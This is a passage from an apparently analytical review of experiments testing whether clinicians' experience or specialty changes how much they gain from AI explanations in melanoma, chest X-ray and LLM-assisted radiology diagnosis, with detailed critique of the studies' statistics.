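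Leaving out *v* is a serious error because it forces the modeled gain to be the same for all readers with the same experience. Many readings from one unusual reader would then count as strong evidence about experience, and the confidence interval for *β*₃ would be too narrow.

The case term lets the conclusions extend beyond the images in the test. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations. The original study found that people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, this result held for two text classification tasks but not for a logical reasoning test. A statistical model for melanoma should also let the effect of explanations vary by case, since an explanation may help with one lesion and mislead on another.

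Researchers can test whether experience protects readers when the AI is wrong by adding a term to the model for whether the AI's prediction was correct and letting it interact with *E* and *X*. Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis included a related term that let each person respond differently to correct and incorrect advice. People varied almost as much in how far they deferred to the AI as they did in judgment, so a person's accuracy with AI would change if the AI made more mistakes.

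A mixed model also handles unreliable gains better than a simple correlation does. It estimates how much of the spread in gains is due to chance and how much reflects real differences between readers, so noise doesn't systematically pull the estimated relation towards zero. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* reports that such models can recover correlations without attenuation from few trials per person. The interval is wider, however, because 16 images provide limited information.

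Statisticians adjust estimates for individual readers towards the average, which is called shrinkage. With a reliability of 0.17 and an average gain of 2.8 points, a dermatologist who improved by 12.5 points in the 2025 study would have an estimated real gain of about 2.8 + 0.17 × (12.5 − 2.8) = 4.4 points. Yu and colleagues shrank their radiologists' gains in a similar way to avoid overstating the differences between individuals.

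### Adjusting for experience

Some studies report adjusting for experience, but this does not test whether experience affects how much clinicians benefit. A model with *β*₁*E* and *β*₂*X* but no *E* × *X* term has a single effect of explanations for everyone, on the model's scale. Suppose explanations raise novices from 60% to 70% and leave experts at 80%. With equal groups, a model of the percentages that only adjusts for experience would give an effect of 5 points for explanations and 15 for being an expert. Both figures are correct averages, but they don't show that only novices benefited.

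An effect of experience on performance with AI doesn't show whether experience predicts gain either. In a meta-analysis of fracture detection, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians performed worse with AI than senior experts did, after adjustment for the type of scan. The juniors may still have gained more, since they probably started lower. If the outcome is the gain, the coefficient for experience does test moderation, because the gain is already the difference between scores with and without AI.

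### Percentages and odds

Whether clinicians' gain from explanations varies with experience can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose explanations raise novices' accuracy from 60% to 70% and experts' from 90% to 93.3%. Novices gain more in percentage points (10 versus 3.3), but the odds of being correct rise by a factor of about 1.55 in both groups.

| | Predictions alone | With explanations | Gain in points | Odds before and after | Odds multiplied by |
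|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 70% | 10.0 | 1.5 and 2.33 | 1.56 |
| Experts | 90% | 93.3% | 3.3 | 9 and 14 | 1.56 |

Novices gain three times as many percentage points as experts, but the odds of a correct diagnosis rise by the same factor in both groups. Experience therefore moderates the gain on the percentage scale but not on the log-odds scale, where *β*₃ is zero. If both groups instead gained 5 points, experts' odds would rise from 9 to 19 and novices' from 1.5 to 1.86, so the model would show that experts benefit more.

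Both scales are valid. Log-odds are useful for testing whether explanations affect experts and novices differently after accounting for how much harder it is to improve near 100%. Percentages show how many more diagnoses a hospital's clinicians would get right. In the table, explanations lead to 10 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases among novices and about 3 among experts, a difference that matters to patients even though *β*₃ is zero. Researchers can fit the model on the log-odds scale, convert its predictions back into percentages and report both. They should choose the main scale before seeing the data, since the choice can determine whether they find that experience matters.

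## Chest X-ray experiments comparing radiologists with other physicians

Emergency and internal medicine physicians often read chest X-rays at night or on weekends, when no radiologist is available. They have much less training in reading images than radiologists, so researchers can use chest X-rays to compare doctors with different task expertise on the same cases. These experiments compare specialties, and they show much less about whether experience matters within one.

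### Arrows on correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison. The researchers recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada and included 222 in their statistical models. Each physician saw eight cases with a short patient history, an X-ray, and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that determined the diagnosis. A senior radiologist had prepared all the advice, and it was always correct, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

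Physicians could accept the diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification or reject it, and the first two counted as correct. Accuracy is therefore the rate at which physicians accepted the advice. Trusting the advice more would raise their scores, even if they understood the X-ray no better. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, Gaube and colleagues found that physicians often accepted wrong advice.

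The analysis covers six of the eight cases because one X-ray was normal and had nothing for arrows to point at, and a technical problem hid the arrows on another.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 117 |
| Mean years of experience | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Median years of experience | 6 | 7 |
| Accuracy with arrows and the AI label | 94.6% | 86.8% |
| Gain from arrows (points) | 3.4 (P = 0.12) | 5.7 (P = 0.04) |

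Gaube and colleagues conclude that the non-radiologists benefited considerably from the arrows. But they tested the gain only within each group, and their model has no term that lets the effect of arrows differ between specialties. The gain was 2.3 points larger for non-radiologists, and the two P-values imply an interval for that difference from about −5 to 9 points (P = 0.5). The experiment is therefore compatible with the arrows helping non-radiologists much more, helping both groups equally, or helping radiologists moderately more.

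The researchers had planned for 128 physicians in each group and acknowledge that they may have missed small effects, especially between the groups. Reaching 128 would hardly have helped, because an experiment with six usable cases per reader would need about 4,300 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 points.

The gains in the table also combine physicians who thought the advice came from an AI with those who thought it came from a colleague. In the model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 when the advice carried the radiologist's name, but only by about 1.3 with the AI label. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.14), but much of the apparent benefit of "explainable AI advice" may have come from physicians who believed no AI was involved.

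Which group gained more also depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or odds. With both arrows and the AI label, radiologists were right on 94.6% of cases, compared with 88.0% with neither. The other physicians improved from about 77% (calculated by adding up the published effects) to 86.8%. The non-radiologists gained more percentage points (10 versus 7), but the radiologists' odds of a correct answer rose by a larger factor (2.4 versus 2.0).

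Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have been too accurate already for the arrows to help much. The arrows helped radiologists considerably more on the hardest case than on the others, which fits this explanation. They also suggest that a radiologist who reads the written findings already knows where to look. A hospital should keep the arrows for difficult X-rays if the first explanation is right, but could leave them out if the second is.

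### Specialty is not seniority

The radiologists in this experiment had slightly less experience than the other physicians, with a median of 6 years instead of 7, so any difference between the groups can't come from radiologists having longer careers. It could come from their training or the number of X-rays they read, both forms of task expertise, or from some other difference between the specialties. For example, radiologists rated their own knowledge of AI higher, and physicians with more of this knowledge were more accurate.

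A difference in benefit between specialties doesn't show whether years of experience matter within a specialty. If explanatory arrows add 6 points for every emergency physician and 3 for every radiologist, regardless of experience, then specialty predicts the gain and experience doesn't. If gains instead shrink over a career in the same way in both specialties, two groups with similar years of experience will gain about the same on average, and comparing them won't reveal the trend.

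Gaube and colleagues included years of experience in their model. Each additional year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.99 (interval 0.97 to 1.01, P = 0.27). Ten more years would multiply the odds by about 0.90, taking a physician from 90% accuracy to 89% (interval roughly 87% to 91%). So physicians with long careers accepted the correct advice about as often as new ones. But the model only adjusted for experience and did not test whether experience changes how much physicians gain from the arrows.

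The data for such a test are in a public repository, and the physicians' experience ranged from six months to 45 years. But each physician's measured gain would be noisy, because each saw only about three usable cases with arrows and three without. At 90% accuracy, chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If physicians' true gains had a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example with dermatologists, a true correlation of 0.3 between years of experience and gain would appear as only about 0.05 in the data. Detecting a correlation that small would take more than 3,000 physicians.

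Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, broke their results down by both specialty and years. Their 69 physicians were 25 radiologists and 44 anaesthetists, surgeons, internists and emergency physicians. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's diagnosis
- the diagnosis with a heat map
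- the diagnosis with four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of it

In the last condition, called 2-factor retrieval, the reader checks the AI's answer by comparing the new X-ray with the four examples. On the two thirds of cases that the AI got right, the physicians' accuracy was 45% without AI, 64% with the diagnosis, 65% with a heat map and 69% with examples. Each figure has a margin of about 12 points either way, so the benefit of the AI's diagnosis is much clearer than any benefit of the explanations.

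When the AI was right and readers saw the examples, physicians with up to 10 years in practice were right about 70% of the time, and those with 11 or more years about 65%. Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples are most useful for less experienced clinicians. However, these figures show how accurate each group was, not how much the examples improved its accuracy. The 5-point difference could also easily be due to chance, since it has a margin of error of at least 16 points, based on roughly 90 answers from one group and 48 from the other.

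Grouping physicians by years in practice also partly groups them by specialty. Non-radiologists made up 18 of the 24 physicians with 11 or more years and 26 of the 45 with fewer. Comparing years among radiologists alone would avoid this problem, but only six of them had 11 or more years. Together, those six gave about 12 answers per condition on cases the AI got right, so one answer would change the group's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The statistical models adjusted for specialty, years in practice and age, but Solomon and colleagues report no test of whether any of these changed the effect of an explanation.

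### Marked regions or example images

Different explanations could suit different specialties. When the AI's diagnosis was correct, the radiologists in the 2-factor retrieval study were right about 60% of the time without an explanation, 65% with examples and 50% with a heat map. The non-radiologists were right about 70% of the time with either examples or a heat map. Solomon and colleagues conclude that heat maps harm experts.

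That conclusion requires comparing the two groups' gains. The overall average implies that non-radiologists were right about 66% of the time with the diagnosis alone, so heat maps raised their accuracy by about 4 points and lowered the radiologists' by about 10. The difference is 14 points, but with so few answers its interval runs from about −10 to 38. As in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, non-radiologists appeared to benefit more from seeing where to look, but neither experiment establishes that they do.

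Researchers led from Johns Hopkins University tested whether specialty changes the effect of an explanation. In 2022 they gave 132 radiologists and 88 internal and emergency physicians the same eight cases that Gaube and colleagues had used. A simulated AI gave correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Some physicians saw a box around the important region of the X-ray (a local explanation), and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, which the researchers call a global explanation. The advice also included a confidence level, which ranged from 65% to 94%.

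When the advice was correct, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with example images. The specialty that benefited more from boxes depended on the AI's stated confidence (P = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). The table gives the odds ratios for a correct diagnosis with a box compared with an example image.

| | Low AI confidence | High AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
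| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 (not significant) |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 1.1 (not significant) | 5.1 |

The researchers suggest that non-radiologists are easily swayed by a box shown with high confidence, while radiologists are especially sceptical of an example image shown with low confidence. However, to imitate a real system, the researchers also drew more precise boxes and chose more typical example images when confidence was high, so non-radiologists may have needed a precise box, regardless of the stated confidence.

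Averaged over low and high confidence on the log-odds scale, boxes multiplied the odds by about 2.3 in both specialties. So specialty seems to have affected when boxes worked better than example images, but not by how much overall. The experiment also had no condition with advice alone, so its results can't show which specialty gains more from having an explanation at all. The results would look the same whether boxes help and example images do nothing, or boxes do nothing and example images interfere.

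This experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of years in practice. Three quarters of the physicians were residents, and half had between 2 and 4.25 years in practice. The researchers adjusted for years in practice and for whether a physician was still in training, but the interactions they tested involved specialty and the time spent viewing the X-ray.

Boxes worked better than example images in this experiment. In the 2-factor retrieval study, however, radiologists did better with examples than with heat maps. The quality of the explanations may account for the difference. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand to mark the relevant finding, whereas a real AI produced the heat maps, which may have highlighted irrelevant areas. The 2-factor retrieval study also showed four examples instead of one, which makes it easier to see how a disease looks across patients.

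Radiologists with similar experience can want different things from an AI explanation. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), one radiologist with 13 years of experience was mainly interested in the heat map, while another with 14 years wanted the AI to explain how it had reached its answer. Two people are too few to show a trend.

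### Wrong advice and written explanations

The AI advice in Gaube and colleagues' study was always correct, so they couldn't test whether expertise protects readers from AI errors. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians given wrong advice were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example images. Boxes led physicians to accept advice faster whether it was right or wrong.

Radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognising bad advice, at least in their ratings. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points more useful. A direct test of this difference between specialties was significant (P = 0.002 after correction). This gives some support to the idea that expertise helps readers judge the AI's advice. But the ratings covered advice with both kinds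 of explanation, so they don't show that explanations helped radiologists spot the errors.

The 2-factor retrieval study is less informative about wrong advice. On the cases the AI got wrong, physicians were right about 25% of the time in every condition, including the one without AI. These X-rays were so hard that wrong advice could hardly lower the scores further, which is the floor effect described earlier. This weakens Solomon and colleagues' interpretation that physicians fell back on their own expertise.

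*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied wrong advice in much more detail. Its 85 participants, most of them from the United Kingdom and Romania, ranged from medical students to radiology residents. Each read 80 chest X-rays, 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they described findings as a radiologist would. The order of the conditions was random, which avoids the problem of explanations always coming last.

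Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, participants with written explanations were 7.3 points less accurate than those who also saw a heat map, and 6.2 points less than those who saw only a heat map. Participants liked written explanations best. On average, they thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although all versions were designed to be equally accurate.

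Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it correctly describes a cloudy area but attributes it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was relatively accurate, participants agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than without an explanation. Combined explanations worked best when good ones accompanied correct suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than without an explanation.

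A specialist might notice that a well-described cloudy area doesn't fit the suggested disease, while a student might not. Kayser and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens, because they excluded specialist radiologists. They wanted readers who knew enough not to depend completely on the AI but would still engage with its explanations. They recorded each participant's level of training but didn't include it in their statistical model.

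In the model, participants differed little in overall accuracy. On a case that the average participant had a 70% chance of getting right, someone one standard deviation better would have had about a 75% chance. The X-rays varied in difficulty more than twice as much as participants varied in accuracy. Training level therefore can't have had a large effect on accuracy with AI in this group. It could still have affected how much participants gained from explanations, because the model allows for differences in accuracy but not in gain. The researchers already have the data to test this.

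### Newer studies with heat maps

More recent chest X-ray studies have included both specialists and trainees, but some showed the AI's prediction and its heat map together. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), three specialists and three residents in intensive care looked for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray and could revise it immediately after seeing the AI's heat map. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025), Ho, Wu and colleagues had readers examine 125 X-rays unaided and again a month later with the AI's output and heat map. Both studies measured the gain from predictions and explanations combined, so neither replicates Gaube and colleagues' comparison.

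The study by Ho and colleagues is still useful because it covers both profession and seniority. It had 18 readers in six groups of three, including radiographers, who take the X-rays and are often the first to see them. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.965.

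| Readers | AUC unaided | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Postgraduate-year residents | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

Every junior group gained more than twice as much as every senior group. Ho and colleagues found a significant interaction between AI assistance and seniority (P = 0.03). On X-rays without skin folds, which can look like a pneumothorax, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.1 for juniors and 1.4 for seniors, so the difference isn't just a result of measuring gains in percentage points.

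The P-value is probably too small, because the analysis accounted for several readers judging the same patient but not for each of the 18 readers judging 125 patients twice. All the readers saw the AI's output in the second session, so juniors may have improved partly through practice.

The radiographers share a profession but differ in years of experience, a comparison that the studies of different specialties lack. Those with less than a year of experience gained 0.230, while those with more than five years gained 0.039. The senior radiographers gained exactly as much as the senior radiology residents, who had very different training but nearly the same unaided score. Across all six groups, the lower the unaided score, the larger the gain. Skill at the task would explain this pattern better than profession does, and experience seems to matter here because so much of that skill develops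 in the first few years.

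## Experiments with explanations written by language models

In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, readers did worse with a written explanation than with a heat map when the AI was wrong, but no specialist radiologists took part. Three experiments published in 2026 tested explanations written by large language models on people with a wider range of expertise, from members of the public to experienced radiologists.

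### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran the largest of the three (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025). They asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, and 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

Everyone saw 12 images, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of AI output:

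- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it
- the same, with a heat map
- the same, with similar images of the predicted condition
- the same, with a written explanation

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the explanations to support predictions that a separate image classifier had already made. Different people saw different outputs, so practice can't explain a difference in results between the outputs, whereas it could in the melanoma studies that showed explanations last.

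The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points. Unaided, they were right on 69.7% of images.

| Added to the prediction | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | 5.5 | 9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | 6.3 | 10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | 7.7 | 13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.035 after adjustment for participants' characteristics). In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu gives corresponding changes of about 13 and 21 points for written explanations.

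The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, so lay people still gained 2.9 points more with written explanations than with predictions alone. The published intervals imply that this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.10). At these rates, written explanations would do more harm than good only if the AI were right on fewer than about 58% of images.

### Did physicians do best without explanations?

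The physicians had practised for 1 to 25 years, with an average of six. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image. The accuracy of their first-listed diagnosis rose by 25.8 points with predictions alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations. In the MIT News account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction.

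The difference of 8.1 points is about one image in 12, and it wasn't significant (P = 0.268). Its interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so written explanations may have considerably worsened the physicians' performance, made no difference or helped a little. The 153 physicians were divided among four outputs, so only about 38 received each one.

The published title refers to "divergent impacts" on clinicians and lay people, which is a claim about the difference between their gains from explanations. Lay people gained 2.9 points from written explanations and physicians lost 8.1, a difference of 11 points, with an interval of about −2 to 24 (P = 0.10) calculated from the published intervals. This comparison assumes that the two groups did the same task, but Xu and colleagues warn that the tasks aren't directly comparable. Lay people chose between two answers with help from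 a strong classifier, while physicians named one of many diseases with help from a weaker one.

Written explanations may also have made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI (P = 0.018 for the difference). This could matter even if accuracy doesn't improve, because a physician who knows when to be unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient. But this was one of many comparisons, and the result needs replication.

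### Physicians with little to lose

The other main result is that wrong AI advice barely affected physicians. On cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy changed by about 2 points or less with every kind of output, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall".

Without AI, however, the physicians' first diagnosis was right on only 11.5% of images, so there were few right answers for wrong advice to change (a floor effect). By design, each physician saw an average of about 2.5 images that the AI got wrong. That gives about 96 answers for each kind of output, of which about 11 would have been right without AI. With written explanations, lay people's accuracy fell 21.1 points from a starting level near 70%, a loss of roughly 30% of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same share, about three of their answers would have changed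 from right to wrong, and their accuracy would have fallen by 3.5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

Accuracy also can't show whether a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A physician who first guessed eczema and then accepted the AI's wrong suggestion of psoriasis was misled, but scores zero both times. Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would test resistance much better.

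The physicians also often didn't use correct advice. The AI was right on about 80% of cases, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right on only about 33%. When the AI had just given the right diagnosis, they ranked it first only about 40% of the time, though they included it among their three diagnoses about 70% of the time. People who are slow to adopt any suggestion will also resist wrong ones, even if they are no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

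### Students compared with physicians

Physicians and lay people did different tasks, so comparing them could not separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (interval 0.4 to 13.0, P = 0.037). This share also differed significantly with participants' expertise in skin disease.

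This is the study's best evidence that expertise protects people from AI errors, but under its definition, anyone who misses every image the AI got wrong counts as deferential, even if they ignored the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right on 11.5% of images would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and so would probably count as deferential. For a student who ignored the AI and was right on 8%, the chance would be 85%. A small difference in unaided skill could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one observed, even if nobody deferred.

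The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. Less skilled people are more likely to miss the difficult images, whatever they think of the AI. A physician who gets 30% of images right without the AI has a 49% chance of missing two in a row, compared with 90% for one who gets 5% right.

The comparison between students and physicians also pools the four kinds of output. Xu and colleagues conclude that written explanations mislead students more easily than physicians, but the model they describe tests whether students defer more to AI in general. To test whether written explanations widen the gap, the model would need an additional term for each kind of output.

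Comparing students with physicians can't establish Columbia DBMI's claim that resilience scales directly with clinical experience, because the two groups differ in more than years of practice. Comparing physicians with each other would be more informative, since their experience ranged from 1 to 25 years, but Xu and colleagues used years of experience only as a control variable.

Any protection physicians had may depend on forming their own opinion first. In the group with written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output before making their own diagnosis. That group had only about 19 physicians for each order, so the difference is about four people. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two orders.

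### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists from the United States who were much better at their task and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short patient history and one or two CT or MRI scans per case.

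The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three types of output from GPT-4. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis output listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The chain-of-thought output gave step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis.

| Output | Radiologists | Average length (words) | GPT-4 right | Gain over no AI (points) |
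|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 63 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 209 | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 2.5 |
| Step by step | 23 | 189 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 |

The 12.2-point gain (interval 5.3 to 19.2, P = 0.001) combines the effects of the diagnosis and the reasoning. The 7.2-point advantage of the step-by-step output over the standard one (interval 0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.040) is the closest estimate of the gain from explanations. The standard output often restated the findings too, so the comparison is between a long argument and a short one. After adjustment for years of experience and other characteristics, the advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level.

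### One more correct diagnosis

The radiologists with step-by-step explanations also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned at length. That one case out of 20 could account for up to 5 points of their 7.2-point advantage in accuracy.

The published percentages imply that radiologists gave GPT-4's correct diagnosis in 340 of 460 answers (73.9%) in the step-by-step group and 320 of 480 (66.7%) in the standard group. This 7.2-point difference matches the step-by-step group's whole advantage. About 4.5 points come from GPT-4 being right on one more case. The other 2.7 come from radiologists following correct advice more often (92% of the time instead of 89%), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

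Spitzer and colleagues believe step-by-step reasoning worked because it helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 28% with the standard output. The reasoning looks protective only compared with the differential diagnosis, where radiologists followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time.

The radiologists' response to flawed reasoning also casts doubt on the idea that experts benefit by checking the AI's reasoning. Judging by the percentages, half of the 16 correct diagnoses with step-by-step explanations had errors in their explanations. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of the diagnoses with flawed explanations and 90.8% of those with correct ones. They may have noticed the errors and still agreed with the diagnosis, but there is no sign that the errors made them more cautious.

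Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the difference in correctness in two ways. The first was a statistical model that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. In that model, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step output as with the standard one (P = 0.016). This adjustment may overcorrect. The step-by-step group saw many more flawed explanations of correct diagnoses, and a model that treats flawed explanations as a disadvantage adjusts that group's results upward to compensate.

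The other analysis kept only the cases on which the three outputs were equally correct or incorrect in both diagnosis and explanation. The percentages show that only eight cases remained. Accuracy on them was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis drops the cases on which AI support made the most difference. Eight fairly easy cases can't show that the reasoning is useless, but the result leaves open whether it adds anything to a correct diagnosis.

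### Splitting the radiologists at 12 years

Spitzer and colleagues also compared the outputs separately among 46 radiologists with less than 12 years of experience in radiology and 53 with 12 or more. They describe the effects as largely consistent across levels of experience. This description is reasonable, but the groups are too small to show that experience makes no difference.

Each half had about a dozen radiologists per output. Judging by the published intervals, individual radiologists' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 12 points. The gain from step-by-step reasoning is therefore uncertain by about ±10 points in each half, and the difference between the halves' gains is uncertain by about ±14. If less experienced radiologists gained 12 points from the reasoning and veterans gained 2, the experiment would usually fail to detect that 10-point difference. The gains would have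 to differ by about 20 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Using exact years of experience instead of a median split would help somewhat, since the split discards about a third of the information. The data for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* are public, and the survey included a question about experience in years, according to the paper's methods section. Researchers could therefore test whether the advantage of step-by-step reasoning changes steadily with experience. The estimate would still be uncertain by about 7 points for every eight years of experience.

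Spitzer and colleagues also compared general radiologists with subspecialists, such as neuroradiologists. Compared with using no AI, subspecialists working on cases in their own field gained 13.0 points with the step-by-step output and 7.9 with the standard one. The 5-point difference is close to the overall result. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of subspecialty training, because general radiologists worked on all 20 cases while subspecialists worked only on those that matched their field, and at least 22 people belonged to both groups.

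### Persuasive explanations of wrong diagnoses

Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital, including Taehee Lee and Jiyoung Song, studied the effect of well-argued explanations from a language model for wrong answers. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a radiology news report from August 2026, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, first without AI and then with one of two randomly assigned models.

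The stronger model, GPT-5, received image descriptions written by radiologists and was right in 76% of cases. The weaker model, GPT-4o, received the images themselves and was right in 27%. Using such an inaccurate model gave the researchers far more errors to study than the two or three per person in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

In one case, the model diagnosed a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. The mass was really a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers who saw it accepted the wrong diagnosis.

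The study reports its results as odds ratios.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Adequate interaction with the model | 3.82 |
| Higher reader expertise | Adequate interaction with the model | 2.06 |
| Better explanation | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better explanation | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Higher reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
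| Higher reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

If less expert readers accepted 60% of wrong suggestions, the 0.54 would mean that experts accept about 45%, which is substantially lower but still nearly half. If the 1.71 applies to each point on the five-point quality scale, an explanation one point better would raise the experts' rate from 45% to about 58%.

Neither news report defines expertise exactly. AuntMinnie divides readers into high and low expertise, and RT Medical describes the more expert readers as subspecialised in the type of imaging used. If that description is right, the study measured expertise in the task, and its results may not apply to experience measured in years of practice.

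The ten readers made about 1,000 diagnoses with AI, and the P-value for expertise is below 0.001. This P-value is reliable only if the analysis accounted for which reader made each diagnosis. With ten readers, one unusually stubborn expert or trusting novice could considerably change the estimated effect of expertise.

The researchers conclude that explanations benefit people who can critically appraise them. Experts did accept fewer wrong suggestions, but this may be because they already knew more of the answers. Suppose experts know the diagnosis in 55% of cases and other readers in 40%, and everyone accepts the model's suggestion whenever they don't know. Experts would then accept 45% of wrong suggestions and the others 60%, an odds ratio of 0.55. This is almost exactly the reported figure, even though nobody in the example evaluates an explanation.

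Testing the researchers' conclusion would require checking whether a better explanation of a wrong diagnosis sways experts less than it sways other readers. AuntMinnie reports a different interaction, in which experts' decisions depended less on the model's confidence than other readers' decisions did (odds ratio 0.79, P = 0.008). Higher model confidence went with better decisions, so paying less attention to it isn't necessarily a strength. All the readers saw explanations with the model's suggestions, so the study couldn't measure how much anyone gained from the explanations.

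### Average gain or response to errors?

If expertise mainly protects readers from wrong advice, its effect on their average gain depends on how often the AI is wrong. If experts accept 45% of wrong diagnoses and other readers accept 60%, as above, experts would accept about 4 fewer wrong diagnoses per 100 cases with the stronger Seoul model and about 11 fewer with the weaker one.

The Seoul results don't establish that expertise matters only when the advice is wrong. An odds ratio of 0.54 for accepting wrong suggestions is equivalent to 1.85 for rejecting them. The odds ratio for adequate interaction in general, which presumably also includes accepting correct suggestions, was slightly higher at 2.06. The two figures come from different statistical models and are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that experts were worse at using correct advice.

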